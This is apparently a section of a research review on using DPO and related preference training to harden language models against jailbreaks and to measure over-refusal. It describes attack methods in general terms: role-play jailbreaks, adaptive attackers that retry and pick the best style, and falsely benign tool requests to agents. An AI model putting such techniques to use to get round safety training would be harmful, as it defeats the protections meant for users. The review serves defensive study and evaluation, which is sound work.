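The most direct evidence comes from Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, who used each target model's own unsafe answers as the rejected responses in their Egida pairs. They trained the models on six groups of topics and 11 attack styles, then tested them on illegal weapons and drugs, non-violent crimes, and health, using nine other styles. The original models had given more unsafe answers to two of those nine styles than to any other style.

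A model therefore can't pass this test by memorising topics or templates. But seven of the test styles are variants from one source, FuzzLLM, and another comes from ReNeLLM, which also supplied two of the training styles. The researchers average ASR over styles, so their main figure mostly reflects one family of attacks.

The four target models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Their developers had already trained them with DPO, so Egida measures the effect of a further round. Training each model on its full set of pairs lowered its attack success rate (ASR) by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the drop came within the first 2,000 pairs, except for Qwen-7B, which improved steadily with more pairs. The longest runs would cost about $3 in rented computing for a small model and $20 for a large one.

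The model card *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO* gives exact figures for the smaller Qwen model. ALERT is a benchmark of harmful requests, and DELPHI is a set of questions on controversial issues.

| Measure for Qwen-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the Egida test | 47.1% | 32.2% |
| ASR on ALERT requests in Egida's test styles | 54.4% | 41.0% |
| ASR on ALERT's own adversarial prompts | 8.0% | 4.5% |
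| ASR on DELPHI questions in Egida's test styles | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench, main set | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench, hard set | 17.5% | 24.0% |

After training, attacks still worked on nearly a third of the Egida prompts. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report a success rate of about 5% for the most successful attack style, but that figure can't be for this model, because the most successful style must succeed at least as often as the average. It is presumably for one of the Llama models, which became much safer.

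The measured benefit of training also depends on the choice of prompts. The attack success rate fell by almost half on ALERT's adversarial prompts, but by about a quarter on the ALERT requests in Egida's test styles. The original model already resisted most of ALERT's adversarial prompts, which left little room to measure improvement.

### Volume, variety and model family

To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers trained models on pairs covering 1 to 6 topics and 1 to 12 attack styles (a count that probably includes the plain request). More variety lowered ASR in some cases, but not significantly. The number of pairs had a stronger effect.

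This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a diverse set of pairs did far better than an equally large set chosen only for strong contrasts. But they measured how much the difference between the two answers varied from pair to pair, while the Egida experiment's measure was the number of templates and topics. A new template can draw out much the same harmful answer as an old one, so the number of templates may be a poor guide to how varied the pairs are. A developer with few attack styles can apparently still gain a lot by using them to collect more failures.

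Before training on these pairs, the larger models were safer. Once training began, a model's family mattered more than its size, and Llama-8B became safer than Qwen-72B after 1,000 pairs. The researchers found no explanation in the developers' technical reports, since both families had been pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens and had gone through DPO.

Differences between the small and large models may not be due to size, because the large models trained with ten times the learning rate and eight times the batch size. The two small models, Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, shared the same settings, so the difference between them is easier to trust. Still, each model trained on different pairs, and two families are too few to support a general rule about which models respond well.

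### What the training cost

Llama-70B became the safest of the four models and the most likely to refuse harmless requests. After training on nearly 4,000 pairs, it refused more than 20% of the prompts in each of the two OR-Bench sets. Some of its low ASR may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable over the same range of training sizes.

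Llama-70B's score also fell sharply on a test of open-ended answers graded by ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. Its multiple-choice scores hardly changed, so the model probably retained the knowledge but refused to answer or phrased its answers differently.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then trained Llama-8B and Qwen-72B on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. By 50,000, Llama-8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of the hard set. Qwen-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000, although its multiple-choice results fell by around 10%. To reach these sizes, the researchers added randomly sampled, unlabelled data from three outside datasets and applied the training templates to it. The larger runs therefore differ from the smaller ones in the kind of data as well as the amount, and Llama-8B's refusals might not have risen so sharply with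 50,000 carefully checked examples of its own failures.

### The advice against mixing in safe data

The researchers advise keeping safe data out of the training set. They base this on an experiment that mixed Egida pairs with Infinity-Preference, a general preference dataset, which made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. Every mixture gave worse results than Egida pairs alone, and larger shares of general data made the models less safe.

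Adding general data to a training set of fixed size leaves fewer harmful pairs, which alone could raise the attack success rate (ASR). The researchers also plotted ASR against the number of harmful pairs, which should remove that effect, and they report no mixture that did better. The smaller number of harmful pairs may therefore not be the whole explanation.

However, they judged the mixtures only by ASR, so a model that refused every request would have scored best. Developers usually add safe data to keep a model from refusing too much, and the experiment didn't measure that effect. General preference pairs also differ from the harmless requests resembling harmful ones that Meta included for Llama 3 and that Paulus and colleagues included in AdvGame. The result supports only the conclusion that developers shouldn't expect general preference data to lower ASR.

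### What does the harmful answer add?

The Egida experiment can't separate the effect of the harmful answers from that of the safe replies, because the researchers trained every model on both and didn't fine-tune one on the safe replies alone. That control would take little extra work, since it would use the same attacked prompts and safe replies, with supervised fine-tuning in place of DPO. If DPO lowered ASR further than supervised fine-tuning did, the harmful answers could explain at most that difference.

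The closest evidence comes from the DOOR experiments. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training with harmful openings did about as well as DPO or better. Adding a separate loss term that made the harmful answer less likely lowered the attack success rate further. This suggests the harmful answer is useful, but DPO may not make the best use of it.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, took a different approach that needs no preference pairs. They start with two copies of a model. The teacher stays frozen and receives a plain harmful request, which it normally refuses. The student receives the same request disguised as a jailbreak and writes an answer. The teacher then assigns a probability to each token of the student's answer, as if that answer were a reply to the plain request. For each token $y_t$, the training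 signal is

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde{x},y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the jailbreak, $x$ is the plain request, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Summed over the tokens and averaged over the student's own answers, this difference is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. It is zero only if the student answers the jailbreak exactly as the teacher answers the plain request.

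Suppose the jailbreak presents the robbery request as research for a novel, and the student begins its reply with "Sure", which it had given a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 after the plain request, $\delta_t$ is 6.4 and training strongly discourages the word. If the student instead begins with "Sorry", which it had given a probability of 0.3, and the teacher gives that word 0.9, $\delta_t$ is −1.1 and training encourages it.

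DPO and on-policy consistency training both compare the model with a frozen copy. In DPO the copy receives the same jailbreak prompt as the model, so the attack works on it too, whereas in on-policy consistency training it receives the plain request without the jailbreak. Consistency training needs no stored refusals or rejected responses, but the model still learns from harmful answers, because training makes its own answer less likely whenever it complies with a jailbreak. The method can't teach a refusal that the frozen copy wouldn't give to the plain request.

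### Results for on-policy consistency training

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 requests from HarmBench, each paired with a role-play jailbreak, and tested them on another 100. Their baseline was bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which here fine-tuned each model to answer a jailbreak with the refusal it had given to the plain request, so it is close to training on refusals alone.

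The fixed test used one prepared jailbreak per request. For the adaptive test, the researchers trained a separate attacker against each finished model and gave it 40 attempts on each of 83 requests. The attacker succeeded on a request if any of the 40 attempts worked. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Fixed, original | Fixed, BCT | Fixed, on-policy | Adaptive, original | Adaptive, BCT | Adaptive, on-policy |
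|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's text gives conflicting averages for BCT under adaptive attack, so the table uses its detailed results for each model.

BCT achieved a perfect score on gpt-oss-20b but badly damaged the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, so the low ASR doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise harm. On-policy training left the same model at 88.4%. On-policy training did more damage to Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to 59.2% on MATH-500 and from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title.

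On the two Qwen models, on-policy training, which uses the model's own answers, gave better protection than BCT, which imitates refusals, but other differences in training could explain part of this. BCT used a learning rate ten times higher, which may have contributed to the damage. For Qwen3-4B, BCT made five passes over 100 examples, while on-policy training made 18 passes and sampled eight answers per prompt, or about 14,400 answers in total. On-policy training took about 16 hours in total for the three models, while BCT took about 20 minutes.

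Han and colleagues didn't test DPO, so their results don't show whether ordinary preference pairs would have done better or worse. All the jailbreak training prompts were harmful, and the jailbreak experiment had no test of harmless requests in similar disguises, so a student that learned to refuse every role-play request would do just as well in the table.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

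After training on refusals, Qwen3-4B resisted every jailbreak on the fixed list, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 16.9% of requests. The list also made the original models look much safer than they were. Nearly two thirds of its prompts failed before any safety training, so those prompts couldn't show whether training had helped.

One reason for the gap is the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. A test with 100 prompts and one attempt per prompt then has a 61% chance of recording no successes. An attacker who makes 40 independent attempts at each request would succeed on about 18% of requests. Real attempts aren't independent, but a patient attacker can still break a model that scored zero on a short test.

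Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an attacker can also learn from refusals and exploit weaknesses that appear during the test. In this experiment, the attacker was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that revised its prompt using the target's earlier replies and the judge's scores. It had already been trained against the same target with reinforcement learning on 15 other requests.

Attackers can also choose the style that works best, an advantage that averaging over attack styles hides. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the most effective style differed between models, even within one family. If nine styles each worked on 5% of requests, the average ASR would be 5%. An attacker who tried all nine would succeed on 37% of requests if the styles' successes were independent, and on fewer if the styles tended to work on the same requests.

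The Egida test kept some attack styles out of training, which guards against mistaking memorised templates for robustness. Its results are good evidence that training with harmful answers as rejected examples generalises to some unfamiliar wording, but they don't establish how the models would fare against an attacker who tries repeatedly or makes a well-informed choice of attack.

An adaptive test can overstate robustness too. Han and colleagues' attacker started from examples of role-play jailbreaks, the same family that the models had trained on, and the researchers didn't try automated suffix searches or coded text. The attacker learns by comparing the scores of eight attempts at the same request. If the target refuses all eight, every score is zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. A near-zero ASR could therefore mean that the model has few weaknesses or that the attacker never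 succeeded once and so couldn't improve.

The scoring method can also hide partial failures. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how convincing and how specific it was, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the two ratings added up to at least 8. An answer rated 4 and 3 would count as a successful defence, even though it might contain some useful harmful detail.

Two other studies from 2026 attacked models trained with DPO or a closely related method, and neither found near-complete resistance. AdvGame's defenders complied with about a quarter of requests under GCG, and PAIR succeeded about as often against the Qwen2-7B model that the Balanced DPO study trained with ordinary DPO. The test sets and judges differ too much to rank these models against those of Han and colleagues, but both studies suggest that preference training leaves weaknesses an adaptive attacker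 can find.

### Long conversations

Each Egida prompt is a single message, so the results don't show whether the same training helps when a conversation starts harmlessly and gradually becomes dangerous. It may not, since DPO gave Llama-3-8B no extra protection against multi-turn attacks in the DOOR experiments.

However, the training pairs contained no long conversations, so the failure may come from the data rather than from preference training itself. A pair could use such a conversation as its prompt and a harmful final reply as the rejected response. The chosen reply would have to show a good recovery, which was rare in Anthropic's early comparisons.

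### Agents with tools

Repeated attempts matter even more when a model can act. Halloran's *MCP Safety Training* (2025) studied models that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. If such a model complies even once with a request that exposes a password or opens a computer to outsiders, later refusals don't undo the damage.

The study focused on "falsely benign" attacks, which ask for something harmful in a casual tone and without alarming words. For example, a user might politely ask to look through system logs because they could contain login details. Halloran used language models to search about 34,000 reports from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for attacks that an agent could carry out with ordinary file tools. This produced 1,150 attack requests. Training used 1,035 of them and an equal number of harmless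 requests.

The 4,410 preference pairs covered both attacks and harmless requests. For an attack, the chosen response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected response was the series of tool commands that would carry it out. For a harmless request, the chosen response used the right tools and the rejected one used their opposites, such as writing to a file instead of reading it.

Halloran sampled ten answers to each attack and counted a strict refusal only if the model refused all ten times. Among eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest strict refusal rate both before and after DPO. Its rate rose from 23.8% to 34%, so it still complied at least once with about two thirds of the attacks.

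DPO raised the strict refusal rate by an average of 87% relative to each model's starting point. The increase was only 45% for models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or distilled from models trained with it. All the models still accepted nearly all harmless requests, so the weak results don't reflect a trade-off with over-refusal in this test.

More training didn't solve the problem. One 14-billion-parameter model's training converged within 15 passes over the data, and its strict refusal rate was about the same after 90 passes as after 30. Halloran also tried ten versions of the DPO loss on a small Llama model, and the standard one worked best. The pairs may have been too easy, because a fixed refusal message looks nothing like a list of tool commands. A model could quickly learn to separate the two without learning to spot a suspicious request. The rejected responses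 came from the attack dataset, not the target models, and the study didn't compare them with the models' own failures.

The same examples helped much more when Halloran put relevant ones into the prompt. Without further training, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate to 73.4%, and combining it with DPO raised it to 79.8%. The examples evidently contained information that could help the model refuse, but DPO alone hadn't taught the model to use much of it.

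Even for this best combination, the result depends heavily on how many answers the test samples. The model refused 97% of the time on average (an ASR of 3%), but for about one attack in five, it complied in at least one of its ten answers. The test also sends each request to the model directly, so it doesn't measure resistance to instructions hidden in a web page, which Halloran identifies as a wider threat to agents.

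## Do they make models refuse harmless requests?

Training on harmful rejected answers often makes a model refuse more harmless requests, but the size of the effect varies with the model and the rest of the training data. A lower attack success rate doesn't by itself show whether the model recognises harm better or just refuses more requests in general.

### Why refusing everything lowers the loss

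If every prompt in a dataset is harmful, the chosen responses will usually be refusals and the rejected responses compliant answers. Training can then lower the loss by making refusals more likely and compliant answers less likely for any prompt, harmful or not. This widens the gap between the log-ratios for every pair. Because no pair contains a mistaken refusal, the loss falls just as far as it would if the model had learned to recognise harmful requests.

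The reference model doesn't prevent the trained model from refusing harmless requests. The method behind DPO penalises drift from the reference model, but the loss measures that drift only on prompts in the dataset. If those prompts all concern crimes, the loss doesn't directly limit how much the model's responses to questions about computers change.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but starts with the same words as a request to kill a snake. A model that refuses whenever it sees "how to kill" would get the training pairs right but wrongly refuse this question. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers used a language model to extract the cues that trigger refusals, and found that models refused harmless questions more often when the questions were closer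 in meaning to those cues.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models may refuse harmless questions even when trained on correct safety labels, and that existing remedies do little to explain why.

Supervised fine-tuning can quickly teach a model to refuse harmless requests. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models only on refusals of harmful Arabic prompts. Three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

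Training against harmful answers can have a similar effect even when the data contains no refusals. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) trained models on ordinary answers to ordinary prompts and trained them away from harmful answers to toxic prompts. As the models became safer, they also refused more harmless prompts that looked toxic, although the researchers had hoped that leaving out refusals would reduce over-refusal. The trade-off was similar with either of two training losses.

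One possible reason models refuse harmless requests after this training is that harmful and helpful answers start in much the same way. A robbery plan and a guide to stopping a computer program may both open with "Here are the steps". Zhao, Cai and colleagues found that DPO mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Making that opening less likely after a harmful prompt could therefore also make it less likely after a harmless one.

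### Separating recognition from caution

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test whether a listener can hear a faint tone. A listener who says "yes" more often will catch more tones and raise more false alarms without hearing any better. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called discriminability:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

For refusals, $H$ is the share of harmful prompts that the model resists and $F$ is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. The function $z$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1.

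The formula treats the model as if it gave each prompt a danger score and refused when the score passed a threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and $d'$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both $H$ and $F$ but leaves $d'$ unchanged. If the model gets better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, the curves move apart and $d'$ rises.

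Suppose a model resists 70% of harmful prompts and refuses 10% of harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.81. After training, it resists 95% and refuses 35%. Its attack success rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, but $d'$ has risen only to 2.03, so most of the improvement comes from a lower threshold for refusing. If the trained model refused only 12% of harmless prompts, $d'$ would be 2.82, a much larger gain in its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

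Calculating $d'$ requires both harmful and harmless prompts of a similar kind. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) includes 600 toxic prompts alongside its harmless ones, so that a model can't do well just by answering everything.

### Did AdvGame improve recognition?

AdvGame's harmless seeds should discourage a model from refusing everything. Paulus and colleagues report results for harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak but don't calculate $d'$, so the values in the last column of this table are this report's own calculations from their published rates.

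| Model and training | Harmful prompts resisted | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 41.4% | 1.2% | 2.04 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 27.2% | 1.81 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 93.6% | 30.1% | 2.04 |
| Llama, AdvGame with squared loss | 93.7% | 21.2% | 2.33 |
| Llama, AdvGame with GRPO | 98.5% | 54.4% | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 30.4% | 0.0% | about 2.37 |
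| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 58.9% | 1.6% | 2.37 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 91.5% | 5.6% | 2.96 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with squared loss | 92.2% | 8.4% | 2.80 |
| Qwen, AdvGame with GRPO | 77.7% | 6.4% | 2.28 |

AdvGame left Llama's $d'$ unchanged at 2.04, so a lower threshold for refusing could alone explain the whole fall in the attack success rate. The GRPO version resisted still more attacks but refused over half the harmless prompts, and its $d'$ was almost the same. These three versions of Llama seem to differ far more in caution than in their ability to recognise harm.

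Qwen became both more cautious and better at recognizing harmful prompts. If its $d'$ had stayed at 2.37, it would have resisted about 78% of harmful prompts at a threshold where it refused 5.6% of harmless ones. It actually resisted 91.5%, up from 30.4%. By this estimate, greater caution accounts for most of the rise, and better recognition for the last 13 percentage points or so.

These calculations depend on small numbers of refusals. Nearly all the published rates are consistent with a test set of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. If that was the test set, the original Llama refused only three harmless prompts. Its $d'$ would have been 2.43 with one such refusal and 1.76 with six. The trained Llama could therefore be somewhat better or worse than the original at recognising harm.

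The original Qwen refused no harmless prompts, and because $z(0)$ is minus infinity, its $d'$ has no finite value. The table therefore uses a common correction that counts zero refusals as half a refusal, or 0.2%. If the original Qwen's true refusal rate were below about one in 4,000, the trained model's apparent gain in $d'$ would vanish, and 250 prompts are too few to rule that out.

A model can also resist a harmful prompt without refusing it. AdvGame's judge preferred answers that redirect the user to safe information, and the attack success rate counts such answers as safe. Zbib and colleagues count only refusals as resistance. Annotators examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts and found 25 harmful answers, nine refusals that were mixed with other content or leaked some of it, six confused or irrelevant answers and four safe redirections. A model's $d'$ can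 therefore depend on what counts as resistance.

The two bell curves may also have different widths. If so, $d'$ can change when only the threshold moves, and the error could be large for models with very different thresholds, such as the original and trained Llama.

### Alarming words and suspicious structure

On XSTest, AdvGame made the same Llama model slightly less cautious. It answered 88.0% of harmless prompts, up from 84.4% before training. Its rate of harmful answers to the unsafe prompts rose from 0.5% to 1.0%, or from one prompt to two if all 200 were used.

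Paulus and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of over-refusal. XSTest tests for refusals triggered by alarming words, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts test for refusals triggered by the structure of a jailbreak. Llama seems to have learned to associate that structure with harm while becoming slightly less sensitive to individual words.

The difference is even clearer with another method, representation rerouting. When it was applied to Llama-3-8B, the model answered 82.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 48.4% of WildJailbreak's, so a developer who tested only with XSTest would have missed most of the over-refusal.

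This matters for models trained on Egida pairs, because most of the harmful prompts in those pairs are disguised with jailbreaks. Based on the published rates, Qwen-7B's $d'$ rises after training from 1.01 to 1.17 when the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench's hard set, and from 2.11 to 2.36 when they come from its main set. The model may have become slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it could show the same increases if it had only learned to refuse disguised requests, because OR-Bench's prompts have no jailbreak disguises.

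The choice of loss can also matter. Cherednichenko and Klypa's averages for HarmBench and the hard part of OR-Bench give a $d'$ of 2.14 for DPO and 2.95 for Suan. These figures are rough because they combine averages over eight model families, but they suggest that Suan's lower refusal rate isn't only due to a higher threshold for refusing.

### Preference training on safety reasoning

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear example of growing over-refusal. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reason about written safety policies before answering. They first fine-tuned it on 90% of a set of 5,000 safety examples and 5,000 general ones, holding out the rest for evaluation, and then applied DPO.

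To get rejected responses, the researchers used another model to write misleading beliefs and placed these before the prompt, which led the target model to produce flawed reasoning. They refined the beliefs over 100 rounds to make the target model's answers more harmful. The chosen responses came from the target model without the added beliefs.

| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
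|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on BeaverTails | 76.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe answers on WildChat's unsafe prompts | 31.0% | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks | 51.1% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 98.8% | 91.8% | 80.7% |

DPO helped most on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. But it also made the model refuse about one in five harmless XSTest prompts, up from about one in 12. Combining the WildChat and XSTest results gives a $d'$ of 2.47 before DPO and 2.44 after. With the jailbreak results in place of WildChat, $d'$ falls from 2.95 to 2.50. These values are approximate because the harmful and harmless prompts come from different sources, but they give no sign that DPO made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

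Kumarage and colleagues also built pairs the usual way, by having a safety classifier pick the best and worst of several answers from the fine-tuned model. After DPO on these pairs, safety reached 100%, but the model answered only 51.82% of the harmless XSTest prompts. They attribute this to severe overfitting.

Harmful rejected answers probably don't explain that result, because these pairs contained few of them. The reasoning in both the chosen and rejected responses followed the safety policies closely, and their scores differed little. When all the candidates are fairly safe, a classifier may score the most cautious one highest, so the model learns to prefer extra caution. Training on the pairs with deliberately flawed reasoning produced much less over-refusal (19.3% compared with 48.2%).

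In *Unintentional Unalignment*, by contrast, training on pairs of refusals made models comply more often. Pairs of safe answers can apparently make a model either more or less likely to refuse, depending on how the two answers differ.

### Fewer false refusals in Hausa

DPO doesn't always increase over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and had people correct 3,000 of them. They tested each model on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and Gemini judged the responses.

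| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of refusals (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning on all 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

After fine-tuning on the corrected examples, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO then reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse fluently during fine-tuning but only learned when to refuse during DPO.

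The untuned model's results cast doubt on that conclusion. It also refused every harmful prompt and only 9.6% of harmless ones, because its Hausa was too weak to engage with many requests. After DPO, the quality of the refusals fell almost to the untuned level, with 94% to 95% rated low. DPO may have undone much of the fine-tuning, including the tendency to refuse too often.

Likelihood displacement could produce this pattern. If DPO made the fluent refusals less likely along with the harmful answers, the model would lose its new Hausa phrasing and refuse harmless prompts less often. The study doesn't report the probabilities that would confirm this.

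The helpfulness scores are another reason for caution. The judge labelled each answer to a harmless prompt helpful, partly helpful or refused, and a partly helpful answer counted as half. A model that refused 11% of prompts should therefore score at least 44.5%, even if every other answer was only partly helpful. The published scores after DPO are 25.5% and 23.5%. At least one of the two measures, the refusal rate or the helpfulness score, must use a different definition, and many of the answers that didn't count as refusals may have been useless.

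Since every version refused all the harmful prompts, the test can't show whether any of them recognised harm better. A model with stronger Hausa would make the test more informative, because it could comply with a request it failed to recognise as harmful.

### Harmless look-alikes as a counterweight

Training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, like those Meta used for Llama 3, can counteract over-refusal when the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected response is a refusal. For example, if a novelist asks how a fictional gang might argue before a robbery, the chosen response would be the scene and the rejected response would be "I can't help with that".

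A simple calculation shows why the proportion matters. Suppose training could only add the same push towards refusal, $s$, to every prompt. The gap between the log-ratios would be $s$ for a harmful prompt and $-s$ for a harmless one. If a share $q$ of the pairs are harmless, the average loss is

$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta s)-q\log\sigma(-\beta s),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta s)=1-q$. With no harmless pairs, a stronger push always lowers the loss. At $\beta=0.1$, the best push is about 29 nats with 5% harmless pairs, 14 nats with 20% and zero with 50%. In an evenly split dataset, a uniform push can't reduce the loss below its starting value of 0.69, so the model has to distinguish between prompts to make progress.

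If the harmless half of the training prompts consists of recipes and homework questions, a model can reach a low loss by answering those and refusing anything that mentions weapons or killing. It would then also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. The harmless prompts therefore need to contain the same words and disguises as the harmful ones.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this idea by matching harmless training examples to the cues that set off refusals. This substantially reduced over-refusal across several model families and safety-training methods while keeping a strong defence against jailbreaks. The study mostly detected refusals by keyword, so it may have missed answers that avoided the question in other ways.

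*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a safety training dataset of 262,000 examples. The researchers found that training on both plain and disguised harmful requests was important for making models safer while limiting over-refusal. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how the same prompts would affect safety or over-refusal in preference training.

Paulus and colleagues note that adding varied harmless prompts written like jailbreaks is a known remedy for a weak attacker, but they left such prompts out of AdvGame's training to isolate the effect of the game. Llama's compliance might have dropped less if they had included them.

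Writing enough look-alikes by hand is slow. *EVOREFUSE* generates them by evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the harmless ones that are more successful at causing refusals. This resembles the search for new jailbreaks, except that the goal is to find unnecessary refusals. Karaman, Zabir and colleagues (2025), in *POROver*, use preference optimization to reduce over-refusal because they consider the nature and amount of training data major causes of the problem.

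### An even split of pairs in Arabic

Zbib and colleagues first added helpful examples to the refusal-only fine-tuning, which stopped the models from refusing everything. They then ran DPO on 10,000 harmful prompts, with a refusal chosen over a harmful answer, and 10,000 harmless prompts, with a helpful answer chosen over a refusal.

Their test set had 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, all written by people. The large number of harmless prompts makes its false-refusal rates much more precise than AdvGame's. Each table cell gives the share of harmless prompts refused, then the share of harmful ones. The figure in brackets is $d'$, again calculated separately from the published rates.

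| Model | Before training | After mixed fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% (1.95) | 16.5% / 92.3% (2.40) | 16.3% / 88.1% (2.16) |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% (2.08) | 22.0% / 92.8% (2.23) | 31.3% / 96.2% (2.26) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% (1.87) | 22.6% / 92.8% (2.21) | 17.9% / 86.1% (2.00) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% (1.91) | 18.6% / 92.4% (2.33) | 13.7% / 89.5% (2.35) |

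Mixed fine-tuning raised $d'$ for all four models. DPO then hardly changed $d'$ for Llama and Qwen-7B, but moved their thresholds in opposite directions. It lowered $d'$ for ALLaM and Qwen-3B. An even split of pairs therefore prevented the collapse seen with refusals alone, but didn't improve recognition beyond what fine-tuning had achieved.

This may be partly because the harmless prompts came from a general Arabic preference collection, while the harmful ones were translated from BeaverTails. If the two groups differed in topic and style, a model could tell them apart without learning much about harm. The researchers also picked each fine-tuned version partly by its results on this test set, which gives fine-tuning a slight advantage over DPO.

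The choice of rejected answer also seems to matter. In another version of the data, the harmless pairs ranked two helpful answers and contained no refusals. One Llama model trained this way refused 29.5% of harmless prompts, but another refused 74.8%, with a $d'$ of just 0.57. The researchers arranged the data file differently for the two runs but didn't control the order in which the optimiser saw the examples. With only one run per arrangement, the results show that the setup was unstable but don't identify the cause.

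Good results in one form of a language may not carry over to another. Many people write Arabic in Latin letters, a form known as Arabizi. Mixed fine-tuning raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless Arabizi prompts from 49.6% to 57.1%. The researchers suggest that training only on standard Arabic may be part of the reason.

### When general preference data weakens refusal

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing general preference data with Egida pairs. Unlike look-alikes, general pairs mostly teach a model which of two helpful answers is better, and they can make it less willing to refuse harmful requests.

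In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 100,000 instructions that included some refusals. They then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points across three test sets.

The refusal rate fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful, and by 51.9 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts, which closely resemble its safe ones. A higher threshold for refusing would produce this pattern, since the model would still refuse blatantly harmful requests but answer less obvious ones. Poorer recognition of harm could also explain the drop, and the refusal rate on harmful prompts alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

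Earlier training affected how much DPO reduced the model's refusals. Lu and colleagues also trained a version whose last 500 million tokens of pretraining consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those answers. After fine-tuning, it refused no more often than the version that finished on ordinary web text, but DPO then reduced its refusals by only 24.0 points. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the two models' refusal rates before DPO.

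This helps explain why adding general data to Egida pairs raised the attack success rate. General pairs push the model towards answering, whether or not a request is harmful. Look-alike pairs also reward answering, but only for requests that the model should answer and that contain the same cues as harmful ones.
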